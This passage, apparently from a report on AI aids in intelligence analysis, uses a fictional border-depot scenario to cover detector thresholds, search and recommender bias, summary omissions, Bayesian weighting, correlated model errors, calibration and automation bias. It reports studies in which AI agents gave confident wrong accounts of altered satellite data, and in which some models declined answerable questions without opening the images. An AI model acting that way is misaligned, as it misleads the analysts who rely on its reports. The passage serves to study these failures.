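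The stricter threshold makes the analysts' workload bearable but misses six more launchers. To find those six, the analysts would have to check about 956 more alerts, or roughly 160 per launcher. At half a minute per image, that is 80 minutes of work for each launcher.

An engineer can plot this trade-off but can't say which point on it is best, because that depends on how much harm a missed launcher would do, which is for the commander or minister to judge, and on how many hours the unit can spend looking, which its manager knows. They should set the threshold together, and set it separately for different places and times. While vehicles are gathering at the depot, it makes sense to lower the threshold for that stretch of border only. Without a deliberate decision, the threshold will probably rise gradually, because analysts see every false alert and complain about it, but nobody sees the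 missed launchers.

Analysts can find out what the detector misses by checking a sample of the rejected images, but this takes a lot of work. At the stricter threshold, the detector rejects 99,938 images, eight of which show launchers. An analyst who checked 500 of the rejects at random each day would find a launcher about once every 25 days. Even if an analyst checked 3,000 at random and found none, the day's rejects could still contain up to about 100 missed launchers, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

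Sampling most heavily just below the threshold is more efficient. Six of the eight missed launchers are among the 956 images that score between the two thresholds, and checking 100 of those a day would turn up a launcher on about half of all days. The other two score so low that only luck or another source will reveal them, and these may be the ones under camouflage nets. When an agent or an intercept reveals a launcher, the unit should check how the detector scored old images of that place. This takes almost no work and tests the detector on targets that somebody actually tried to hide.

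All of this assumes that somebody has defined the target. America's Maven system mainly looks for specific things that its trainers have chosen. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs it, was sifting millions of detections a day, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) reports that the agency's head, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, worried most about threats his analysts might miss. He wanted Maven to detect anomalies as well, such as a truck in an unexpected place or a weapons facility that suddenly goes quiet. That might help with surprises, but most unusual things are harmless, so precision is likely to be poor, and nobody can calculate recall without a list of the anomalies that mattered. A patient adversary can also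 change what counts as normal, for example by gathering vehicles at the depot every autumn so that an autumn build-up looks ordinary.

### Search and the hypothesis already held

When analysts run their own searches, their expectations affect the results. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them, and who is therefore likely to type "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". The search engine returns pages about risks, and the searcher takes them as confirmation without noticing that the query was one-sided.

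The example comes from *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), which tested the effect in 21 studies. Prompting people to correct for their narrow searches had limited success, but changing the search engine or chatbot to return broader results did encourage them to update their beliefs. Analysts have more training and more at stake than people looking up caffeine, but reminding them to keep an open mind probably has little effect either.

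*Breaking Past AI's Confirmation Bias* (Shea, 2021), written for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, describes the same problem in intelligence work. In its example, an analyst gets a lead that a country is using a chemical agent in a new weapon. The search engine returns documents that match the analyst's queries, and the recommender adds documents similar to those already in the file, so evidence for the weapon accumulates. The analyst sees nothing to suggest that the country bought the chemical for another purpose, and publishes. But the analyst has hardly looked for another purpose, so finding no evidence of one means little.

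Shea proposes two corrections. The first is to search more broadly. The analyst retrieves a large set of documents, and a clustering program groups those with similar wording, which may bring up topics the analyst hadn't considered. A second program uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. It suggests related search terms, the analyst runs new searches, and the cycle repeats. The program needs to be trained on relevant texts so that, for example, it learns from weapons reports to associate "mustard" with gas rather than ketchup. In the depot example, it might suggest "flatcar" as a term related to "tank", which could lead the analyst to freight bookings.

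Shea acknowledges that the method has limits. Clusters can form around meaningless words, and somebody has to guess how many clusters to ask for. More seriously, the collection still leaves out anything far outside the scope of the first queries.

In his second correction, the analyst breaks the hypothesis into smaller claims, and the software searches for evidence for and against each one. An attack from the depot would need ammunition, field hospitals and soldiers whose leave has been cancelled, and the tanks should have no scheduled return date. A search on that last claim could find the freight booking directly. This looks like the better of the two corrections, because a wider search still selects documents by their similarity to what the analyst already has, whereas a claim about the tanks' return leads to different documents. Shea conceded in 2021 that analysts avoid mapping arguments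 this way because it is laborious. Language models can now draft the claims and queries in seconds, so the labour is less of an obstacle. However, he tested neither correction.

Handing the whole search to an AI agent does not remove the problem. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted a hypothesis before the agent searched a collection with balanced evidence for a right and a wrong answer. Planting the wrong hypothesis cut accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between models. The agents went wrong at different stages. Two versions of GPT-5.6 retrieved less of the contrary evidence, Qwen3-Next mostly left it unopened in the results, and Claude Haiku opened it but still answered wrongly. The experiment can't show whether the agents favoured the hypothesis themselves or deferred to the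 user who suggested it. If the depot analyst asks an agent to "find evidence of attack preparations", that request plants a hypothesis, and the effect for the analyst is the same under either explanation.

Analysts also have less chance to step in when a machine chooses what they read. In *Teaming up with information agents*, van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht (2021) describe a tool they built at the Dutch research organisation TNO. Its agents collect evidence for rival explanations of an incident, such as a drone near a military site. They warn that when the agents work alone, the analyst cannot correct their mistakes, control which sources they open or steer them in a promising direction. They favour a mode in which the analyst and agents work together, but had not yet tested it.

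### Recommendation and its feedback loops

A recommender can repeat this narrowing every day without anyone typing a query. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) examines what this could do to intelligence analysis. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which funded the work, was trying to automate a daily summary for each intelligence worker, similar to the one the American president receives.

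No program can directly observe what an analyst needs, so most recommenders rely on engagement, meaning clicks, ratings and reading time. In Stray's model of the resulting loop, the recommender displays some reports, and reading them shifts the analyst's beliefs, which influence which reports the analyst opens next. The recommender treats each click as a sign of relevance and displays more of the same. If the depot analyst opens the reports on tanks on Monday, more of them will appear near the top on Tuesday, and people tend to click on whatever is near the top. The loop can also affect a whole office, because recommenders use one person's clicks to rank items for others. Stray cites experiments on music recommendation in which initially random rankings led to large differences in popularity.

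A second feedback loop is slower but may matter more, because analysts also influence what the agency collects. An analyst who expects an attack asks for more satellite passes over the tank park. The passes produce more pictures of tanks, and nobody asks for railway records. Stray quotes Paul Pillar, a former American intelligence officer, on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Pillar said policymakers kept urging the agencies to look under certain rocks, and the quantity of reporting that followed made whatever was there seem a bigger problem than it was. Policymakers caused that bias, but a recommender could produce a similar one without anyone intending it.

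Stray reviewed other people's research and ran no experiment. The most consistent support for the loop comes from simulations, in which artificial users drift toward narrower material. But the programmers typically assume that people come to prefer what they have already seen, which builds in much of the result. Evidence from real users is less clear. One review of hundreds of studies found that digital media use and political polarisation tend to go together. But when researchers paid people to stay off social media for several weeks, polarisation fell in some settings and rose in others. The loop may be weaker for analysts because they have an assigned question and an editor, which most people on social media lack. A recommender might also broaden an analyst's reading by suggesting reports from people other than the colleagues who phone.

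The simplest remedy Stray considers is user controls, such as a button that asks for older reports or more varied sources. But few people use such controls, and they have to notice the bias before they can correct it. He finds it more promising to have people rate a sample of the recommender's output against professional standards. An agency might adapt the IC Rating Scale, which American agencies already have for scoring finished reports. Because skilled raters are expensive, he also suggests training a model to predict their ratings and using its predictions to rank new items, much as YouTube and Facebook do with user surveys. He says this could make a recommender as unbiased as a careful human analyst, but no better.

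Ratings would make the software less likely to promote reports only because they attract clicks, but on their own they would not recover the freight booking. Raters who see only the recommender's selections can mark each report as relevant and sound without learning what it left out. Stray suggests asking raters about a whole set of items instead of single ones. This helps a little, but they would also need a sample of the unselected reports, just as the imagery unit needs a sample of its rejected images.

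### What summaries leave out or invent

Summaries have the same weakness. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission is hard to verify because it leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. A reader can check a doubtful sentence against the source, but finding an omission requires reading the source itself, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

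*OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) reports that evaluations now find omission to be the most common failure in machine summaries of patient records. Lin built a program that learned which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to include, using older summaries written mostly before language models were common. It lists the important-looking sentences that a machine summary has left out, in under 20 seconds and for at most 13 cents. An agency could build a similar program for intelligence reports. It would probably catch a missing tank count but not the freight booking, since past analysts rarely mentioned freight.

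Models also often fail to report that their sources disagree. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that models given about 1,000 words of text containing two contradictory answers nearly always gave one and didn't mention the other. The models had been told to answer with only a name, which discouraged discussion, but they still left most of the contradictions unmentioned when that instruction was removed.

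Longer answers leave more room for disagreement. For *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had three of the smaller models write short reports on 100 contentious topics from web pages that disagreed. About half of the claims in the reports were supported by one supplied page and contradicted by another. Detailed instructions to hedge and note conflicts barely helped. With them, the share fell from 51.3 to 50.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 53.9 to 55.8 per cent for Qwen3. The measure is harsh, because it may count a report that fairly attributes opposite views to two sources as making two one-sided claims. Liu and colleagues call this result suggestive rather than conclusive.

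The order of the documents matters too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. They estimated how much each source contributed to a summary and found a bias toward the first. In one set of tasks, the first document accounted for 69 per cent of a small model's summary. Another model drew unevenly on its sources when summarising conflicting viewpoints, even though they supported 92.5 per cent of its claims. An analyst who checks only whether each claim has a source would miss this imbalance.

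Models also invent things or get them wrong. In reports on computer attacks, *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) found thin or missing accounts of who the attackers were and how the attack had become possible, along with errors in technical details such as the traces an intruder leaves. A report can also mislead without inventing anything. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 machine-written reports on five disasters, all drawn from social media posts, with 121 reports by humanitarian organisations. The machine reports covered the expected topics about as fully, but in the three disasters with the most material they reproduced only 5.4 to 11.0 per cent of the figures in official reports from the same day. The main problem was the source material, since 85 to 90 per cent of the machine reports' figures appeared in the posts but most of the official figures never did. Similarly,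 a depot summary with three sentences under "Logistics" will look complete even if triage removed the freight booking hours earlier.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed research on AI systems that work from public sources. None of the papers it covered showed a system that fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which includes giving a traceable source for every claim and saying openly where sources disagree.

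A separate check for conflicts seems to work better than a general instruction to be careful. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions from web pages, identified the claims on which those pages conflicted, and gave the models that information for a second attempt. One Google model's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent when it received only an instruction to weigh the evidence. Because models tend to favour documents placed early in the input, the depot analyst can also run the summary twice with the documents in opposite orders. If a statement appears in only one version, the analyst should open the originals behind it first.

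## Weighing a verdict whose reasons cannot be inspected

A detector that looks for missile launch vehicles has flagged one of the images in the depot analyst's queue, but the analyst cannot tell whether it responded to a launcher, a crane of about the same length or a shadow. The flag is still evidence, just as a smoke alarm is evidence of fire to someone who does not know how it works. How far it should change the analyst's mind depends on how often the detector flags launchers compared with how often it flags such cranes and shadows.

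### What one flag is worth

The rule for combining new evidence with earlier beliefs bears the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman. CIA staff began testing it for warnings of war in the 1960s. One of them, Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, writes it this way:

R = P × L

P is the odds of one hypothesis over another before the evidence arrives, L is the likelihood ratio, and R is the revised odds. His example is a report that foreign troops are deploying to a border. If an analyst thinks such a deployment is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, L is 2 and the odds of war double.

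With three explanations it is easier to work with probabilities. Suppose that before the flag the analyst gives exercise a probability of 0.80, attack 0.10 and deception 0.10. (Only two of the 40 past build-ups came before attacks, but the radio traffic has made the analyst more worried than that.) Suppose also that the detector raises a flag at 10 per cent of exercises, 80 per cent of attack preparations and 80 per cent of deceptions, which would include real launchers or good dummies. The analyst multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a flag:

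- exercise: 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08
- attack: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08
- deception: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

The products add up to 0.24, which is the overall chance of a flag. Dividing each product by 0.24 gives one third, so all three explanations are now equally likely.

Entropy, a measure from information theory, puts a number on how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each explanation, and entropy is measured in bits. It is zero when one explanation has all the probability, 1 bit when two are equally likely and 1.58 bits when three are. At the depot it has risen from 0.92 to 1.58 bits. The analyst was fairly confident of an exercise and now considers all three explanations equally likely, which is the correct response to the evidence. The detector was useful because it added ambiguity, though a manager who judged decision aids by how certain they made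 people would count this as a failure.

A useful aid does reduce the spread on average. If the detector had raised no flag, the probability of exercise would have risen to 95 per cent and entropy would have fallen to 0.35 bits. That outcome had a 76 per cent chance, so the average entropy after consulting the detector is about 0.65 bits, down from 0.92 before.

Entropy, however, does not account for what is at stake. Suppose again that moving a reserve brigade to the border is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack exceeds 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the minister should already be moving it, and a flag that raises the chance to 33 per cent doesn't change that. Only the absence of a flag, which nobody would have reported, could have changed the decision, because it would have lowered the chance to under 3 per cent and kept the brigade at home.

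### When a second aid agrees

Suppose another company's detector, with the same error rates as the first, now flags the same depot. If the two detectors make their errors independently, the analyst can apply Bayes' rule again, and the combined probability of attack or deception rises from 67 to 94 per cent.

But both companies may have trained their detectors on the same photographs, and both detectors may be working from the same image, so whatever sets off one would also set off the other. In the extreme case, the second flag would always follow the first, whatever the true explanation. Its likelihood ratio would then be one, and the probability should stay at 67 per cent. Treating the second flag as new evidence would be double counting, like counting two newspapers that printed the same agency story as two witnesses.

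Partial copying also greatly weakens the second flag as evidence. Suppose the second detector copies the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently the rest of the time. After a first flag, the chance of a second is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 under attack or deception, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 under exercise. The second flag's likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.6, and the probability of attack or deception reaches only 77 per cent.

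The analyst sees the same two flags whether the right answer is 67, 77 or 94 per cent. With two human colleagues, the analyst could ask what each had looked at and learn that both relied on Tuesday's image. Fisk (1972), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes a CIA experiment that checked systematically for this kind of overlap. In September 1969, six analysts made weekly estimates of the chance of a Soviet attack on China and listed the events that had influenced them. The organisers merged the lists so that each event appeared once. For example, if one analyst listed a Soviet diplomatic probe of American reactions and another listed a war-related contact between Soviet and American officials, the organisers treated these as two descriptions of the same event.

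For five of the six analysts, Bayes' rule gave lower probabilities of war than intuition did, and no war came. This is weak support for the method, since anything that lowered the estimates would have seemed more accurate that month. A better argument for it is that, unlike two opaque detectors, it left a record of how the analysts weighed the evidence. The records show, for instance, that one analyst treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant while another took it as a strong sign against war.

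How much two models' errors overlap makes a large difference. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other accepts 5 per cent, both accept the same false claim in 0.5 per cent of cases when their errors are independent. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the figure is 5 per cent. A moderate correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5 per cent, about five times the figure for independent errors.

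In tests on 15 open models, up to 37 per cent of the claims that both models in a pair accepted in their answers were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal states, mixed pairs had less correlated errors than pairs from one family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models still accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from one family. With a second way of reading the internal states, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

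The same work offers a partial check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The analyst gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "there are more launchers than last week" and "there are not more launchers than last week". If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the analyst can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

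Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of questions, the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent voters would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Most of the shortfall remained after allowing for some questions being harder than others.

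*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions.

The same pattern appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation would occur between any good forecasters, including people, because an unlikely event gives them all large errors at once.

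Better models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. None of these experiments involved launch vehicles, and image detectors trained on separate archives might share fewer errors. To find out, an agency would have to test its own pair of detectors on images whose correct labels are known.

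*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people and an exercise with 16 senior officials. The decision-makers were readier to trust findings from AI when other, interpretable sources supported them. That is sensible if the other source is independent, but an agent's report may go back to a foreign officer who read an assessment based on the same detector. Hughes and colleagues also warn about chains of models, in which one model's output becomes another's input. At the depot, a language model that writes the morning summary might read the first flag and mention "launch vehicles", and a hurried analyst could mistake the summary for a third source.

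A booking of freight wagons to take the tanks home would be much more useful than a third detector, because it would distinguish attack from deception. Both detectors raise flags equally often for those two, so even a hundred independent flags would leave them equally likely. If the chance of such a booking is 0.50 under exercise, 0.05 under attack and 0.50 under deception, finding one after the first flag would cut the probability of attack from 33 to about 5 per cent. Entropy would be 1.23 bits, almost the same as the 1.26 bits after two independent flags, but the minister would be much less alarmed because two flags put the probability of attack at 47 per cent.

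### When the right explanation is missing

The calculation so far has included deception. Suppose instead that the software has only two labels, "exercise" and "attack preparation", with the same eight-to-one starting ratio. The table compares the results.

| Situation | Exercise | Attack | Deception | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three explanations, before any flag | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.92 |
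| One flag | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 |
| Two flags, independent errors | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.26 |
| Two flags, second repeats the first | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 |
| Two explanations, before any flag | 89% | 11% | left out | 0.50 |
| One flag | 50% | 50% | left out | 1.00 |
| Second flag repeats the first but counts as new | 11% | 89% | left out | 0.50 |

If the second flag only repeats the first, the correct probability of attack is 33 per cent, with entropy at its maximum. The software displays 89 per cent and an entropy of 0.50 bits. Leaving out deception raised the probability of attack from 33 to 50 per cent, and double counting raised it from 50 to 89 per cent. The case is as ambiguous as it was after the first flag, but the display makes it look as if two aids have resolved it. If the neighbouring army is bluffing, the software's conclusion is the one the bluff was meant to produce.

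A hypothesis can also be so broad that it conceals a better one. Zlotnick discusses a large country that threatens a small neighbour and moves troops to the border. The troop movements are strong evidence of invasion if the alternative is that nothing much will happen. But "no invasion" also covers the possibility that the large country will apply every pressure short of invading. The movements are almost as likely in that case as they are before an invasion, so the likelihood ratio drops to about one. The strength of evidence therefore depends on which alternatives have been listed.

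Later CIA work faced the same difficulty. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes reports from the 1970s that tracked four hypotheses about war in the Middle East. The analysts knew that this list was incomplete, and Schweitzer quotes the Prussian general Moltke the Elder's remark that the enemy always has three courses open to him and usually takes the fourth. The four probabilities still had to add up to 100 per cent.

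Bayes' rule does not show when the true explanation is missing from the list. Suppose new images of the depot show soldiers unloading tents and water purifiers because the army is preparing a relief operation after an earthquake across the border. If this scene has a 1 per cent chance under each of the three explanations, the likelihood ratios are all one and the probabilities do not change. The low figure of 1 per cent is the sign of trouble, but the last step of the calculation divides it out. Software could display it instead. The analyst could also keep a fourth category called "something else" as a useful reminder, although nobody can say how often the detector would raise a flag under it.

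A language model isn't confined to two labels, so it might notice that the right answer is missing. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested this with 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Each question included an option to abstain and had two versions, one with the correct answer among the choices and one with a wrong answer in its place. Removing the correct answer raised the abstention rate of eight recent models by only about 5 percentage points on average.

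Removing the correct answer would hardly affect a model that couldn't identify it in the first place, but this explains only part of the result. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol chose the correct answer well over half the time when it was available, yet abstained in just 2.1 per cent of cases when it wasn't. ChatGPT Astra's abstention rate rose more, from 63 to 74 per cent, but it was already abstaining on most questions when the correct answer was available. No Arctic specialist checked the questions, so a few of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible. Even so, if an analyst gives a model three explanations and it picks one, the analyst has learned very little about whether a fourth is needed.

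### Unfamiliar data and tampering

The figures 0.10 and 0.80 describe how the detector performed in the past. They may not apply to a new camera or a type of launcher that entered service last year, and an analyst cannot tell from the flag whether they do. Performance can also decline while the software stays the same, because current conditions come to differ from those in the training data. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which models degraded over time in 91 per cent of the cases examined.

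An experiment published in November 2026 shows that users may get little warning when the data are wrong. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI agents raw satellite records and asked how the land at each site had changed. For 22 of the questions, the researchers altered one satellite's data, usually by scaling its values by up to 20 per cent from 2018 onwards, and left the other satellites' data unchanged. Of the answers that had been reliably right, 53.5 per cent became wrong, nearly always in the direction of the alteration. Removing a few images at random, as a control, changed only 12 per cent.

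The agents could have caught every alteration by comparing satellites. In one run, the agent noticed that a second satellite's record diverged from the altered one, but still reported a decline in vegetation that had never happened. Agents attributed the change to the instrument in only 3.5 per cent of the runs with this kind of error. In others, they attributed it to drought or land clearing, explanations that a busy reader would accept.

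Zhang and colleagues made crude alterations to imitate a faulty sensor. An adversary can be more selective, and doesn't need access to the data. Small, deliberate changes to an object's appearance can alter a classifier's output, and camouflage nets and inflatable dummies are even cheaper. Suppose the neighbouring army has learned what the depot detector responds to. If it is planning a real attack, it hides its launchers, which cuts the chance of a flag from 0.80 to 0.20. If it is bluffing, it parks dummies in the open and raises the chance to 0.95. After one flag, the probability of attack is still 10 per cent, while the probability of deception has risen to 49 per cent. An analyst using the old figures would put the probability of attack at 33 per cent.

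### Stated confidence and abstention

Many aids attach a confidence score to their output. Analysts can read the score as the probability that the output is right only if it is well calibrated for the case in hand. Calibration, like precision, depends on the base rate. If a score of 0.90 was accurate in a test where half of the images contained a launcher, then where only one image in a hundred contains one, the same score means about an 8 per cent chance of a launcher.

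A language model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how sure they were. They used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if the model was 90 per cent sure and 0.36 if it was 60 per cent sure. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.1875 on average.

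Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this finding depends on a near-tie between those two. The five failures matter more to an agency, because a user who saw only those models' fluent answers would have no reason to suspect them. All 15 models have newer successors, so an agency would need to test whichever model it uses.

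The newer agents in the satellite experiment also varied widely in how closely their confidence tracked their accuracy. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy was 13.5 points lower on questions that required mapping from images than on simpler calculations, and its stated confidence was 11 points lower. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 25.7 points lower, but its stated confidence was only 3 points lower.

An aid can also decline to answer. This is often the right response to ambiguous evidence, but it makes the aid harder to assess. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) explains that assessing such a system requires two figures, its coverage (the share of cases it decides) and its error rate on those cases. A detector that declined whenever there was snow on the ground might have a very low error rate but be useless throughout a snowy winter.

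In 2025, models seemed to abstain too rarely. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. They found that training models to reason step by step made their abstention 24 per cent worse on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states could reflect that a problem had no solution even when the models still answered it.

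One likely cause is how developers score models. As *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out, a test that counts only correct answers never penalises a guess, so it rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Telling the model about the stakes only partly helps. The same paper cites a case study in which four leading models abstained more often as the stated confidence threshold for answering rose, but at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent they would still have scored better by never answering.

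The results from late 2026 are more mixed. The satellite experiment included 12 questions with too few clear images to support any conclusion, and each agent tried each one three times. Most agents correctly reported insufficient evidence in at least 33 of their 36 attempts, though Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. Three OpenAI models also declined to answer 46 to 67 per cent of the time on one group of questions that did have answers, mostly without opening an image. When they did answer, they were right in 85 to 98 per cent of runs.

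"Insufficient evidence" can therefore mean that the images don't settle the question or that the aid barely processed them. The depot analyst can often tell which by checking the log of what the aid opened, if the system keeps one. A refusal can also be evidence. If the detector declines more often over camouflage nets, a run of refusals at the depot is a reason to examine the site more closely.

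### Trusting an instrument by its record

There is a good argument that none of this requires the analyst to see inside the model. To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst needs to know how often a flag appears under each explanation, but not why the model raised it. A doctor can use a pregnancy test without knowing its chemistry, because trials have established how often it is wrong. On this view, a flag from an opaque detector with a known error rate is better evidence than the judgment of a colleague who gives eloquent reasons but has never tracked how often they were right.

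Some of the early CIA work supports this. Zlotnick describes the practical analyst as longing for evidence whose value comes from something like actuarial statistics, and concedes that more of it would do more good than any formal method of reasoning. Schweitzer calls the identification of military units in photographs a perfect application of Bayes' rule. Ten tanks might have a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the picture if the unit is a motorised rifle battalion, and a 10 per cent chance if it is an infantry unit. Those figures were at first analysts' guesses, later supplemented by a study of known units. He writes that political questions had no such objective probabilities.

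The argument works when the agency has tested the instrument on many cases with known answers, under conditions like the present ones, and keeps checking it for changes. The tests must also include opponents trying to fool it. Anyone combining it with a second instrument needs to know how often the two are both wrong on the same case. Hughes and colleagues propose a formal accreditation programme for AI systems in British intelligence, in which each organisation would check a system against the specific problem it is meant for.

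The depot's own archive is too small to justify this kind of trust. Suppose the detector, run on old images, flags four of the 38 past exercises. The observed rate is about 10 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 25 per cent. After a single flag, the probability of attack or deception would be 87 per cent if the true rate were 3 per cent, but 44 per cent if it were 25 per cent. Even if the detector flagged both past attacks, its true rate for attacks could be as low as 16 per cent, and the archive has no confirmed cases of deception from which to estimate a rate.

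The analyst can get more out of the detector by estimating separately how accurate it is and how often launchers, or convincing dummies, are present under each explanation. Thousands of images from other places might show that it finds 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of depots without any. If launchers or dummies are present in 9 per cent of exercises and 89 per cent of attacks and deceptions, the two sets of figures together give the 0.10 and 0.80 used at the start.

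The first set can come from a test laboratory, and the analyst can accept it without knowing how the detector works. The second is a judgement about the neighbouring army, and testing the detector will not improve it. An analyst who knows that this army took launchers on its last three exercises should raise the 9 per cent, which makes the flag weaker evidence.

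## How people respond to machine advice

The depot analyst's aid has labelled 200 vehicles overnight. Checking each label against the image takes two minutes, so checking them all would take nearly seven hours, and the minister's office wants its answer by morning. The analyst has to accept most of the labels unchecked, which is sensible when time is limited, but the same habit can let a serious mistake through.

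### When it makes sense not to check

A check is worth making when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *e* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from leaving the error in place and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose 2 per cent of the vehicle labels are wrong, a check catches nine errors in ten, and a mislabelled lorry causes half an hour of confusion later. A check then saves about half a minute on average (0.02 × 0.9 × 30) but takes two minutes, so the analyst should accept the label. The analyst should, however, check the label for the activity as a whole, "attack preparation". If it is wrong one time in ten, and two hours of checking would reveal half of those errors, the check is worthwhile whenever a mistake would do more harm than losing 40 hours of work, and a false warning of war would do far more.

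An analyst therefore shows automation bias by passing on "attack preparation" unchecked, but not by accepting the vehicle labels unchecked. Ignoring contrary evidence the analyst has already seen is also automation bias, because using that evidence takes almost no effort.

Even then, the contrary evidence shouldn't always prevail. Suppose that on a question with two possible answers the analyst is right 80 per cent of the time and the aid 99 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the aid is right 96 per cent of the time, so the analyst should usually accept its answer. But this assumes that the aid is as accurate on the present case as on average. If the neighbouring army has built dummies that reduce the aid's accuracy to 50 per cent but don't affect the analyst's, the aid is right in only 20 per cent of disagreements.

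High accuracy also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. An analyst who spends two minutes checking each output will find an error about every 20 minutes if the aid is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, the analyst will find one about every 33 hours, and few people would stay alert that long. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

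A more accurate aid may still be safer, even if analysts check it less. Out of 1,000 outputs, an analyst who checks half the work of an aid that is wrong 10 per cent of the time lets about 50 errors through, while one who never checks an aid that is wrong 1 per cent of the time lets through about ten. The harm depends on what the aid gets wrong. Errors scattered among the lorries do little harm, but if the errors are the launchers under camouflage nets, the aid fails when the minister most needs it, and the analyst has lost the habit of checking. An analyst who stops checking also stops learning how accurate the aid is, and may not notice if it gets worse.

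### The flight simulation of 1999

Much of the later research builds on an experiment with a simulated flight task. *Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did the task alone with people who had a computer to monitor events and recommend actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when they passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

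Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid made omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

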